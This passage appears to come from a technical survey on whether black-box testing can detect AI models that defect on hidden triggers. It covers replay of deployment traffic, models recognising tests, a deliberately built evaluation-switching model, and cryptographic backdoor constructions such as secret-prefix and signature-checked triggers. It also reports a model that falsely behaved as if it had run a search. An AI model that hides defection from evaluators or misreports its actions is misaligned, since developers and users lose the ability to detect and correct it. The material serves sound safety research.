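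The theorem's factor of a quarter is conservative. If the two models' risks differ by exactly δL and p = (1 − ε)ᵐ, the tester does best by reporting the defecting model's risk after a hit, and the safe model's risk plus δL × p/(1 + p) after a clean record. The expected error is then δL × p/(1 + p) for both models, and no method has a smaller worst-case expected error. In the snow example with 1,000 trips, this error is 0.43, about twice the theorem's figure.

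A test set that matches overall traffic can still under-represent the inputs of some users. Srivastava gives the example of a language model whose test set contains very few toxic prompts, although some users write mostly in toxic language. If toxic prompts are the triggers, and one user in 10,000 writes only toxic prompts while the others write none, then triggers make up 0.01 per cent of all traffic, assuming all users are equally active, but 100 per cent of that user's traffic. A test set drawn from the whole population therefore has C = 1 for the population but C = 10,000 for that user.

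The theorem concerns the worst case, and Srivastava notes that it does not imply that typical trained models hide behaviour in this way.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to bring C close to 1 is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results with their forecasts.

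The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared replay with a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Predicted and actual rates were also strongly correlated across 60 pairs of category and release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

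For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 categories that changed most.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. These inputs came from the right deployment, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the test software and the live system. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

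That is encouraging evidence that one model's traffic resembles the next one's, but it covers only averages over behaviours common enough to count. It does not bound C, which depends on the worst-matched kind of input. The researchers also excluded business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so a trigger that occurs only in attached files would never appear in these tests.

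The audit for unknown misbehaviour shows how far real testing falls short of the ideal query count. With about 700,000 sampled replies and no hits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0004 per cent on the rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed more cautiously that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the lowest rate they could rule out to about 0.003 per cent. A behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

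Outside testers have no access to private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. For 95 per cent of the predictions, the real rate of a behaviour was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour must occur at a rate of about 0.003 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

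The old chats were poor predictors of misbehaviour in newer uses. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. This makes C very large for agentic work, and sampling more WildChat conversations does not reduce it.

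### Inputs that no existing data contain

Some differences between testing and deployment remain no matter how much traffic a tester collects. For the model that defects when it concludes that 2032 has arrived, the triggers have zero probability under a test distribution of genuine documents from earlier years. C is then infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee.

Changes in use have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits as reasons old conversations may stop resembling new ones. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those periods. A more capable model may also attract new kinds of work, so releasing it could change the distribution that the tester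 tried to match.

Testers can widen the test distribution to cover inputs they have not seen. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to existing inputs or having other AI systems modify them. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every trigger and makes C finite, but too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so C could be close to 10⁵⁰⁰. The center hopes instead to predict future inputs as well as the model can, by including the model's information about them in the risk estimate, but it does not yet have a method for doing this.

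### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise tests can make ε much smaller than δ even when the requests themselves are realistic. Let μ be the probability that the model mistakes a test for real use, and ν the probability that it correctly takes real use for real. If it defects on a fraction d of the inputs it believes to be real, and on no others, then

ε = μd and δ = νd

so triggers are ν/μ times as common in deployment as in testing.

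Williams and colleagues measured something close to these probabilities. They showed complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2, the model that produced them, and asked whether each conversation was an evaluation or real use. They also used a monitor to look for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or overseen.

| Source of conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming in the model's reasoning |
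|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it wrongly classified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

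If these classifications matched the model's own beliefs, μ would be about 0.0001 for the scheming tests and 0.95 for the replayed conversations. If the model also defected on 1 per cent of the inputs it takes to be real, a tester would need about three million scheming tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a defection, but only about 320 replayed conversations. This assumes that the model is no better at recognising tests among the inputs on which it would defect than among other inputs.

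A model may be able to tell real conversations from replayed ones even when their averages are similar, because a detector that looks for exam questions may miss some other clue. For agentic work, the OpenAI researchers ran a more direct test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm they wanted to predict, so they had another language model simulate the tool responses. A GPT-5.4 judge then had to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access.

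That result depends on the judge, and a more capable model may notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulations of the company's internal coding traffic. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

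The low recognition rates for replayed conversations were measured on GPT-5.2, so testers would have to measure newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, before relying on those rates for them.

### Normative indistinguishability

A model that never mistakes a test for real use has μ = 0, and no number of tests will expose it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this situation normative indistinguishability, meaning that a well-aligned model and a conditionally compliant one give the evaluator exactly the same distribution of observations. The paper's main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to signals that correlate with being evaluated, and that two possible models behave identically on that set but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test confined to the set can distinguish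 the two models.

Assuming that two such models exist already gives most of the theorem's conclusion. The theorem is the ε = 0 case of the two-hypothesis problem, where (1 − ε)ᵐ equals 1 for every m. The more informative questions are whether such models can arise and how strong a signal they need.

A simulation in the paper illustrates the mechanism. An agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava, and every test layout has blue guardrails around the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent respectively. The second agent must therefore have failed on nearly every layout without guardrails. Removing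 them from a single test layout would probably have exposed it, but it is difficult for a tester to know which feature to remove.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in, when both are equally likely beforehand. The total variation distance between its actions in testing and in deployment is then at most

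√(2I)

If the observations reveal nothing about whether the model is being tested or deployed, its behaviour must be the same in both cases. But very little information can permit rare defection. To guarantee that the two defection rates differ by no more than one in a million, the information I would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit also gives no protection against a model that defects at the same low rate in testing and deployment, because its behaviour does not change.

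Santos-Grueiro trained a model called Chameleon from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to show that a language model can learn this kind of switch. Each training request appeared twice, once with a preamble indicating an evaluation and once with a preamble indicating deployment. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" after the evaluation preamble and one meaning "comply" after the deployment preamble. About 1,500 examples and a single graphics processor were enough. On new requests with the original preambles, the model chose the intended label every time.

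The switch worked poorly when Santos-Grueiro reworded the preambles. The model gave the intended label in 15.9 per cent of 2,880 trials and no valid label in two thirds of them.

| Meaning of the reworded preamble | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that compliance under one fixed wording reveals little about behaviour under another. In the same table, the deployment behaviour appeared only once in 1,440 attempts with preambles that had the right meaning but the wrong words. A tester who had guessed the trigger's meaning but not its wording would therefore have had a hit rate of about 0.07 per cent, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single hit.

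Chameleon is limited evidence about ordinary models because its developer built the switch deliberately, announced the evaluation plainly and had the model output labels instead of real answers. Santos-Grueiro presents it only as proof that such a model can exist, and states that the paper does not claim that behavioural testing is useless, that benchmarks are flawed by design, or that a model that complies in tests must be deceptive. On this account, benchmarks validly measure behaviour under the conditions they cover, but their results should not be extended to other conditions.

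## Choosing queries adaptively against a hidden trigger

An adaptive tester can query any input, so with luck or insight the first query could trigger the defection. How much this freedom helps depends on what the tester learns from queries that don't trigger it.

In the following case, a query that misses the trigger gives the tester very little information. A model accepts N different inputs and is either safe or defects on exactly one of them. If it defects, each input is equally likely to be the trigger. The tester knows all this, may make random choices, and has unlimited time to compute between queries.

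Until the tester hits the trigger, the model answers every query as a safe model would. These answers do not reveal which of the untested inputs is the trigger, so the tester cannot use them to choose better queries. Any adaptive strategy is therefore equivalent to working through a list of inputs fixed in advance until one is the trigger. A list of m different inputs contains the trigger with probability m/N.

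A passive tester who draws uniformly at random from the same N inputs will sometimes repeat an input, and finds the trigger within m queries with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵐ. The adaptive tester does better only because it avoids these repeats.

| Number of queries | Chance of a hit, no repeats | Chance of a hit, random draws |
|---|---|---|
| N/100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| N/10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| N/2 | 50% | 39% |
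| N | 100% | 63% |

The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) calls a function a needle if it is zero everywhere except at one point. The best search for a needle among N inputs takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average, while random draws with repeats allowed take N. The saving shrinks if there are more triggers. With 1,000 triggers scattered at random among a billion inputs, a tester who avoids repeats needs 999,001 queries on average, and one who doesn't needs a million.

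For a language model, the saving is practically zero. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so random draws almost never repeat, and no tester can cover a noticeable share of them.

### Deciding whether there is a trigger

A tester who has found nothing after m queries still has to give a verdict. Suppose the tester condemns the model with probability a after a clean record, and always condemns it after a hit. The chance of condemning a safe model is then a, and the chance of clearing a defecting one is

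(1 − m/N)(1 − a)

The tester can keep both error rates at or below one third with N/2 queries, the fewest possible, by setting a, the probability of condemning a model without a hit, to 1/3. A tester who never condemns a model without a hit needs 2N/3 queries for the same bound. Keeping both error rates at or below 5 per cent requires trying nearly 95 per cent of all inputs.

In computer science, this is the problem of computing the OR function, which takes a string of N bits and returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. Here each bit stands for an input and is 1 if the model defects on that input. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 4* (2023) treats the game as a version of OR in which the string is promised to contain at most one 1. Mittal proves in *Yao's min-max for randomized query complexity* that any randomised method that computes OR with an error of at most one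 third needs at least N/2 queries.

That proof relies on Yao's minimax principle, proposed by Andrew Yao in 1977, which replaces randomised strategies with fixed ones that are easier to analyse. A randomised tester can make all its random choices before starting, which amounts to picking a fixed strategy at random. If the tester gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every possible model, its success rate is also at least 2/3 when the model is drawn at random from any distribution. That rate is an average over the fixed strategies, so at least one of them must do as well. Therefore, if some distribution of models makes every fixed strategy with m queries fail more than a third of the time, no randomised tester with m queries can achieve a success probability of 2/3 on every model.

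A harder distribution gives a stronger bound. The University of Ottawa notes assign probability one half to the safe model and one half to the defecting models together. The tester's error after m queries is then at least (1 − m/N)/2 on some model, so reducing the error to one third takes at least N/3 queries. This bound is too low because it averages the errors on safe and defecting models. A tester who makes N/3 queries and declares a model safe if none triggers a defection is wrong about two thirds of the defecting models but never about the safe one, which averages to one third.

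Mittal closes the gap by giving the safe model a probability just above one third and spreading the rest evenly over the defecting models. A fixed strategy that declares the model unsafe after seeing no defections is wrong whenever the model is safe, which is more than a third of the time. A fixed strategy that declares it safe after fewer than N/2 queries misses more than half of the defecting models. The defecting models have a total probability of nearly two thirds, so for N above 6 this strategy is also wrong more than a third of the time.

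### Finding a trigger that certainly exists

A trigger can be hard to find even when the tester knows there is exactly one. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied how many queries it takes to identify an unknown set. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given element belongs to the set, as a black-box tester does when checking whether an input is a trigger. If the set contains a single string of b bits, identifying it can take 2ᵇ − 1 membership queries. For 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text, that is more than a billion queries.

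In the proof, an opponent answers the tester's queries without first choosing a trigger. The opponent keeps a list of possible triggers, which starts with 2ᵇ strings, and answers "no" to every query, crossing the queried string off the list. Each answer removes at most one string. While at least two strings remain, each is consistent with all the answers so far, so the tester cannot tell which is the trigger.

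Accepting some risk of failure reduces the number of queries only in proportion to that risk. When each query reveals only a hit or a miss, Hwang and Seok show that finding the right one of H candidates with a failure probability of at most η takes ⌈(1 − η)H⌉ − 1 queries. For their 24 candidates and a failure probability of one third, this means 15 queries instead of 23.

Angluin also considers superset queries, which test whether a proposed set contains the whole unknown set and, if it doesn't, return a missing element. One such query is enough to find a single trigger. But answering it requires knowing how the model behaves on every input, and nobody knows that for a language model.

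Tolerating errors also makes the task easier. Angluin shows that if the learner may be wrong on inputs with a small total probability, the number of random examples it needs grows only in proportion to b. Property testing allows the same kind of error. With this allowance, the learner can ignore a sufficiently rare trigger.

### Triggers chosen by a hash function

Srivastava extends the argument from a single trigger to a trigger set of rarity ε. A hash function h assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. Srivastava draws h at random from an m-wise independent family, meaning that the numbers assigned to any m different inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

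A polynomial with m random coefficients, calculated in a finite number system, has this property. For any m different inputs and any m values, exactly one such polynomial produces those values, so all combinations of values are equally likely. With m = 2, the polynomial is a random line. Two points determine a line, so knowing its height at one point gives no information about its height at another.

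As a result, whatever the tester has seen so far, the next new input is a trigger with probability ε. Adding this up over m queries gives at most an mε chance of finding a trigger. If ε is one in a million, no strategy with 1,000 queries has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the model.

The exact probability that all m queries miss is (1 − ε)ᵐ, because each new query misses with probability 1 − ε, given that all the earlier ones missed. For testers who never repeat an input, this formula follows from the paper's own lemma, although Srivastava says that it comes from random sampling and doesn't apply to adaptive testers. Against these triggers, an adaptive tester therefore does exactly as well as a passive one, and again needs 2,995 queries for a 95 per cent chance of a hit when ε is 0.001.

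The limit of mε requires much less than m-wise independence. As in the game with one trigger, the tester works through a fixed list until the first hit, so each input on the list only needs to have probability ε of being a trigger. Srivastava's point that pairwise independence is too weak for the argument applies to the claim that every query hits with probability ε regardless of earlier answers, but the limit on the total doesn't depend on that claim.

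Suppose the inputs form a ring and the triggers are one unbroken stretch of it, covering a fraction ε and starting at a random place. A tester who knows this can space the queries one stretch apart. The chance of a hit after m queries is then exactly mε, and the tester is certain to find a trigger within 1/ε queries. A 95 per cent chance takes 0.95/ε queries, compared with about 3/ε for random sampling. If every input is equally likely to be a trigger and misses look like safe behaviour, no strategy can reduce the number of queries by more than this factor of about three at the same level of confidence.

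### What the error bound adds

Srivastava states the result, Theorem 5.1, as a limit on how well a tester can estimate deployment risk. For any adaptive tester with m queries, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

where L is the loss gap between trigger inputs and other inputs, as before. For ε = 10⁻⁶, L = 1 and 1,000 queries, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a scale from 0 to 1.

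A tester can achieve an average error only twice the theorem's figure without making any queries, by always reporting the risk of a safe model. This answer is exactly right if the model is safe. If the model defects, the error averages εL over the random choice of hash function. If the two cases are equally likely, the average error is εL/2.

Testing helps even less than this comparison suggests. If the model is initially equally likely to be safe or to defect, a tester who sees no defections does best to report the safe model's risk. Raising the estimate by r would add r to the error if the model is safe and remove at most r if it defects. The average error is therefore at least about (εL/2)(1 − mε). When mε is small, this is almost the error of a tester who makes no queries.

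The theorem thus gives a lower bound on an error that is already tiny. The chance of detection, at most mε, is a more useful measure of how well the tester can do, because finding a single defection input would let the developer stop the release. Detection can matter even when the risk per use is very small, since a heavily used model may still defect many times.

The proof also treats a clean record as leaving the tester's beliefs unchanged, although a safe model is slightly more likely to produce one. Srivastava works out the bound for values of mε up to 1/8. At 1/8, a tester who started with even odds should lower the probability of defection from 50 to 46.9 per cent after a clean record. The theorem still holds, because the calculation above allows for this shift and gives a stronger lower bound.

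The other detail is the missing condition that deployment must be spread over far more inputs than the tester can query. If every use of the model had the same known input, one query would reveal the risk with zero error. Most uses of language models easily meet this condition.

### A string published after release

In this construction, each input has probability ε of being a trigger, so the average deployment prevalence δ is also ε, the same as in testing, whatever the deployment distribution. Srivastava concludes that, against an adaptive tester, δ can be far above ε only for computational reasons, for instance when triggers are solutions to a cryptographic puzzle.

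That conclusion assumes that nothing connects the deployment inputs with the choice of triggers. A simple example without any cryptography shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the model's builder draws a random 128-bit string, trains the model to defect on every input that begins with it, and keeps the string secret. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely strings, so a tester who tried a trillion every second for a billion years would have less than one chance in ten billion of finding the right one.

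After release, the builder publishes the string and gets it placed at the start of every input, perhaps through the standing instructions that an application adds to each request. This raises deployment prevalence to 1. Even with unlimited computing power, the tester could only have guessed the string, because nothing available before release determined it.

The error in estimating risk is also far larger than Theorem 5.1 indicates. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, the theorem's lower bound on the error is only about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ times L. But the safe model, which has no excess risk, and the defecting model, which has an excess risk of L, are almost equally likely to produce a clean record. No estimate can be close to both values, so the expected error is at least about L/2 for at least one of the models.

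The abstract of Srivastava's paper describes the requirement more accurately, as privileged information on the deployment side, which can be a secret that nobody has revealed yet. Cryptography matters when the tester already has enough data to determine the trigger in principle, but computing it is too difficult.

Once the string is public, a single query exposes the model. A developer could therefore catch the model by repeating the tests after release with newly available material, but not by using more computing power before release.

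### Objections to the premises

These results assume that misses only rule out the inputs already tried. Misses on real models may reveal more, because a network that has learned to react to one phrase may react weakly to similar ones, and a tester could use those weak reactions to guide the search. Hwang and Seok prove that varied answers to wrong guesses can cut the number of queries from H − 1 to about the logarithm of H. But they also describe an attack called BELT that trains a model not to respond to near-copies of its trigger, which removes one source of such clues. Whether misses are informative therefore depends on the model, and a tester who sees only outputs may not know in advance whether they are.

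The results also assume that the tester cannot reliably predict the trigger, though some knowledge of it is allowed. If no input has a probability above w of being the single trigger, m queries find it with probability at most mw, which stays low as long as there are no good guesses. But triggers that people or training processes produce are seldom random strings. They may be dates, names, topics or signs of deployment, and a tester who tries these first will do much better than against random triggers.

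The no-free-lunch theorems concern the search for the highest value of an unknown function. All search methods that avoid repeats perform equally well if and only if every rearrangement of the function's values over the inputs is equally probable. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, object that this assumption makes nearly all functions patternless. They instead use a prior that favours functions a short program can generate. They prove that some methods beat others under this prior, but that no computable method does much better than random search.

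That result is less discouraging than it sounds for a tester who hopes to exploit simplicity, because its main measure is the average number of queries, which a few very long searches can dominate. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the trigger is one of 1,000 likely phrases, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be any of a trillion other inputs. Trying the phrases first gives a 50 per cent chance of a hit within 1,000 queries, compared with about one in a billion for a search in random order. The average number of queries, however, only falls from about 500 billion to about 250 billion. A tester with a fixed budget should care about the chance of a hit within that budget, which good guesses can raise greatly.

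The limits describe the worst case over trigger sets. For every testing method there is a defecting model it will probably miss, but this doesn't mean that any model in use is like that. Srivastava contrasts the hash construction with existing defences against backdoors, which rely on regularities such as triggers that form a cluster in the model's internal features or stop working after small changes to the input. Hash triggers have none of these, and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce them by accident, since a polynomial that resists a million queries has a million random coefficients.

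An attacker doesn't need anything so elaborate, since the 128-bit string is enough. The worst case is a reasonable standard if someone chose the trigger to defeat testing, or if the model itself picks occasions that testers cannot foresee, but it is probably too pessimistic for accidental faults. A developer cannot determine from the theorems which of these situations applies.

### An impossibility result about poisoned training data

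Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a similar-sounding limit for a different task. A detector receives a trained model's parameters and some clean data, and must decide whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. The detector could use the parameters to run the model on any input, so the limit doesn't come from a shortage of queries.

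Detection is difficult because one detector has to work against every attacker whose data differ sufficiently from the clean data. If a data point can take infinitely many values, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does almost no better than chance. This is true even if the detector sees the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed.

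In the proof, the clean data are spread evenly over all possible data points, and the attacker draws replacements from a small, randomly chosen part of them. Each replacement looks clean by itself, so only repeated values could reveal the attack, and these are very unlikely when there are enough possible values. If the number of possible values is finite, the training set size at which detection might become possible grows roughly with the square root of that number. For images in the format of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 10 per cent error rate would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten.

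A black-box tester has less access than this detector but an easier decision after a hit, because the tester can recognise a defection on sight. The detector has no such sign to look for, and the tampering in the proof need not make the model do anything a developer would forbid. The result therefore doesn't imply that forbidden behaviour is impossible to find. Pichler and colleagues point out that backdoor detection has succeeded in specific scenarios, and conclude that it requires assumptions about the attacker or the data.

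## Triggers that a tester cannot compute

Testers can't feasibly find a secret 128-bit trigger string because they lack information about it. With other triggers, a tester may know exactly what condition an input must meet to make the model defect, but finding such an input would take more computation than anyone can carry out.

### The factors of RSA-2048

In his 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a model that defects when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public.

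*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) credits Christiano with the example and uses it to discuss how to contain a deceptive model. If developers removed every detectable difference between training and deployment, such a model could not tell when it was safe to defect. The paper lists differences that would be hard to remove, including an input that is very hard to compute during training but that somebody will probably compute later.

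The model can easily check the factors by multiplying the two numbers, comparing the result with RSA-2048, and rejecting the trivial answer of 1 times RSA-2048. Long multiplication of two 309-digit numbers takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from their product is very difficult, and that the RSA encryption system of 1977 relies on that difficulty for its security. Trying every possible divisor could take about 10³⁰⁸ attempts. Much better methods exist, but no published one can factor a number this large on today's computers. A tester who guessed primes of the right length at random would have less than one chance in 10³⁰⁴ of being right on each guess.

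A tester with unlimited computing power would need only one query, so lower bounds on the number of queries don't measure how hard this search is. Christiano argued that even someone who understands the model perfectly cannot produce a bad input without factoring RSA-2048. A tester with access to the weights might try editing the model so that it acts as if the check had succeeded, but a black-box tester can't.

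The trigger's danger depends on timing. Deployment prevalence δ stays at zero until somebody factors the number, and the model may be out of use by then. Once the factors are public, the model does harm only if they appear in a deployment input before the developer tests the model with them. A deceptive model could shorten the wait by choosing a puzzle that somebody is likely to solve sooner.

### A trapdoor trigger and the gap in its proof

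Srivastava tries to prove a barrier of this kind in Theorem 7.3, using a trapdoor one-way function. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the key length, and "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. A trapdoor is extra information that makes inversion easy. In RSA, the function raises a number π to a fixed power e and keeps the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes, which serve as the trapdoor.

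In Srivastava's construction, each input is a pair (x, π) of n-bit strings, and the model holds a secret key s that selects one function f_s from a family. The model defects when

f_s(π) = x

In testing, x and π are random and independent, so the rarity ε is 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone who holds the trapdoor picks a random x and computes the matching π, so every input is a trigger and δ is 1. Srivastava claims that no efficient tester can tell the safe model from the defecting one with probability more than negligibly above one half.

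The tester in this theorem does not have the trapdoor and cannot compute f_s. If it could compute f_s, it could pick any π, compute x = f_s(π) and get a hit on the first query. Srivastava points this out and calls the restriction on computing f_s essential.

The proof covers testers who invert f_s, compute it forwards, or guess pairs uniformly at random, but not a tester who tries a well-chosen pair. In RSA, 1 raised to any power is 1, so the query (1, 1) is a hit for every key. RSA can still be one-way, because a one-way function must be hard to invert for random inputs but can be easy to invert for a few.

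The same can happen with trapdoor functions other than RSA. Any trapdoor one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings can be altered so that the all-zero string maps to itself and the string that used to map to zero maps to zero's old output. This changes at most two of the 2ⁿ outputs, so the function remains hard to invert and the trapdoor still works, but the pair (0, 0) is now a trigger under every key.

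To repair the proof, the family needs a further property, unpredictability: no pair chosen in advance may satisfy f_s(π) = x for more than a negligible share of the keys. As in the earlier search for a single trigger, m queries then succeed with probability at most mw, where w is the largest share of the keys for which any one pair works. A builder can guarantee this by adding a secret random n-bit string r to the key and requiring

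f_s(π) ⊕ r = x

where ⊕ flips each bit of f_s(π) at which r has a 1. Any fixed pair then works with probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ.

With this repair the theorem's conclusion is true, but it no longer depends on one-wayness. The limit of mw applies even to a tester with unlimited computing power, because the tester doesn't know r. The trapdoor is also unnecessary, since anyone with the key can choose π first and compute the matching x. Like the secret string, the repaired construction works because the tester lacks information.

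The builder can make triggers computationally hard to find by fixing x. Suppose the builder picks a random π*, computes x* = f(π*), and makes the model defect on any π with f(π) = x*. Even if the tester knows both f and x*, finding a trigger requires inverting f on the output of a random input, which is infeasible if f is one-way. Christiano's example has this form, with multiplication as f and RSA-2048 as x*.

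### Unforgeable signatures

A trigger that is one fixed string is easy to block once someone has seen it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, build a very large set of triggers that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Their motivating example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as changing the amount requested by a few pounds.

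The construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature on a message, but making a valid signature takes the signing key. Goldwasser and colleagues split each input into a main part w, one bit y and a section σ as long as a signature. Given any model h, the backdoored model outputs

(−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

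To control the output for a given w, the attacker sets y to choose the answer and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

Srivastava's pairs are RSA signatures in their most basic form, where x is the message, π is the signature, and the check is whether π^e equals x. Cryptographers have long known that such signatures are easy to forge. A forger can use the pair (1, 1), or choose π first and compute x from it. Practical schemes first apply a hash function H to the message and require π^e to equal H(x), so a forger who chose π first would have to find a message whose hash is π^e.

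Goldwasser and colleagues assume strong unforgeability, which rules out all such tricks. An efficient attacker who knows the verification key and can obtain signatures on any messages they choose must still have only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair. Such schemes exist if any one-way function exists, so they don't require a trapdoor function. Srivastava describes their work as using pseudorandom functions planted in training, but its black-box result uses signatures.

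That result, Theorem 5.4, holds for every training procedure, provided that strongly unforgeable signatures exist. It guarantees a backdoor with two properties. The first is black-box undetectability. Let A be any efficient algorithm that queries a classifier and then answers yes or no. The probability that A answers yes differs between normally trained and backdoored classifiers by at most

n^(−ω(1))

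which means that for large enough n the difference is smaller than 1/nᵏ, whatever k is. In this formula n is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys. The proof is short: the two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who could tell them apart by querying would also be able to forge signatures. The other property is non-replicability, meaning that seeing triggered inputs, even for inputs of the observer's choice, does not help the observer make new ones.

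The theorem limits efficient testers as keys grow, but does not give the number of queries needed for any particular key length. It also compares the backdoored model only with the original, so any faults in the original are as easy to find as before. A developer who finds one signed input in the deployment logs can replay it to show that the model has a backdoor, but cannot generate more examples from it for retraining.

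Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check in this construction, so a tester who reads the weights may well notice it and learn that triggers exist. But even with a complete description of the backdoored model, no efficient procedure can find an input on which it differs from the original.

They also describe a simpler backdoor that lacks this protection. It divides the input into n groups of numbers and checks whether the signs in each group match one bit of a secret n-bit string. A fixed input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a black-box tester will almost certainly miss the backdoor. But anyone who reads the network learns the secret string and can trigger the backdoor at will.

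Signatures would also defeat Hilton's plan to expose the 2032 model by randomising article details. Suppose the model contains a news organisation's verification key and defects only on an article dated 2032 that carries a valid signature from that organisation. Random details would almost never include a valid signature, and only the organisation could produce such an article before 2032.

### Getting the check into the model

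Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who builds the network directly. Many attackers can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attackers cannot install a trigger check that no efficient algorithm can learn. A training procedure that installs a check from labelled examples is itself an algorithm for learning that check, so a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and recover the check.

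Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two checks of the same form, each with a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

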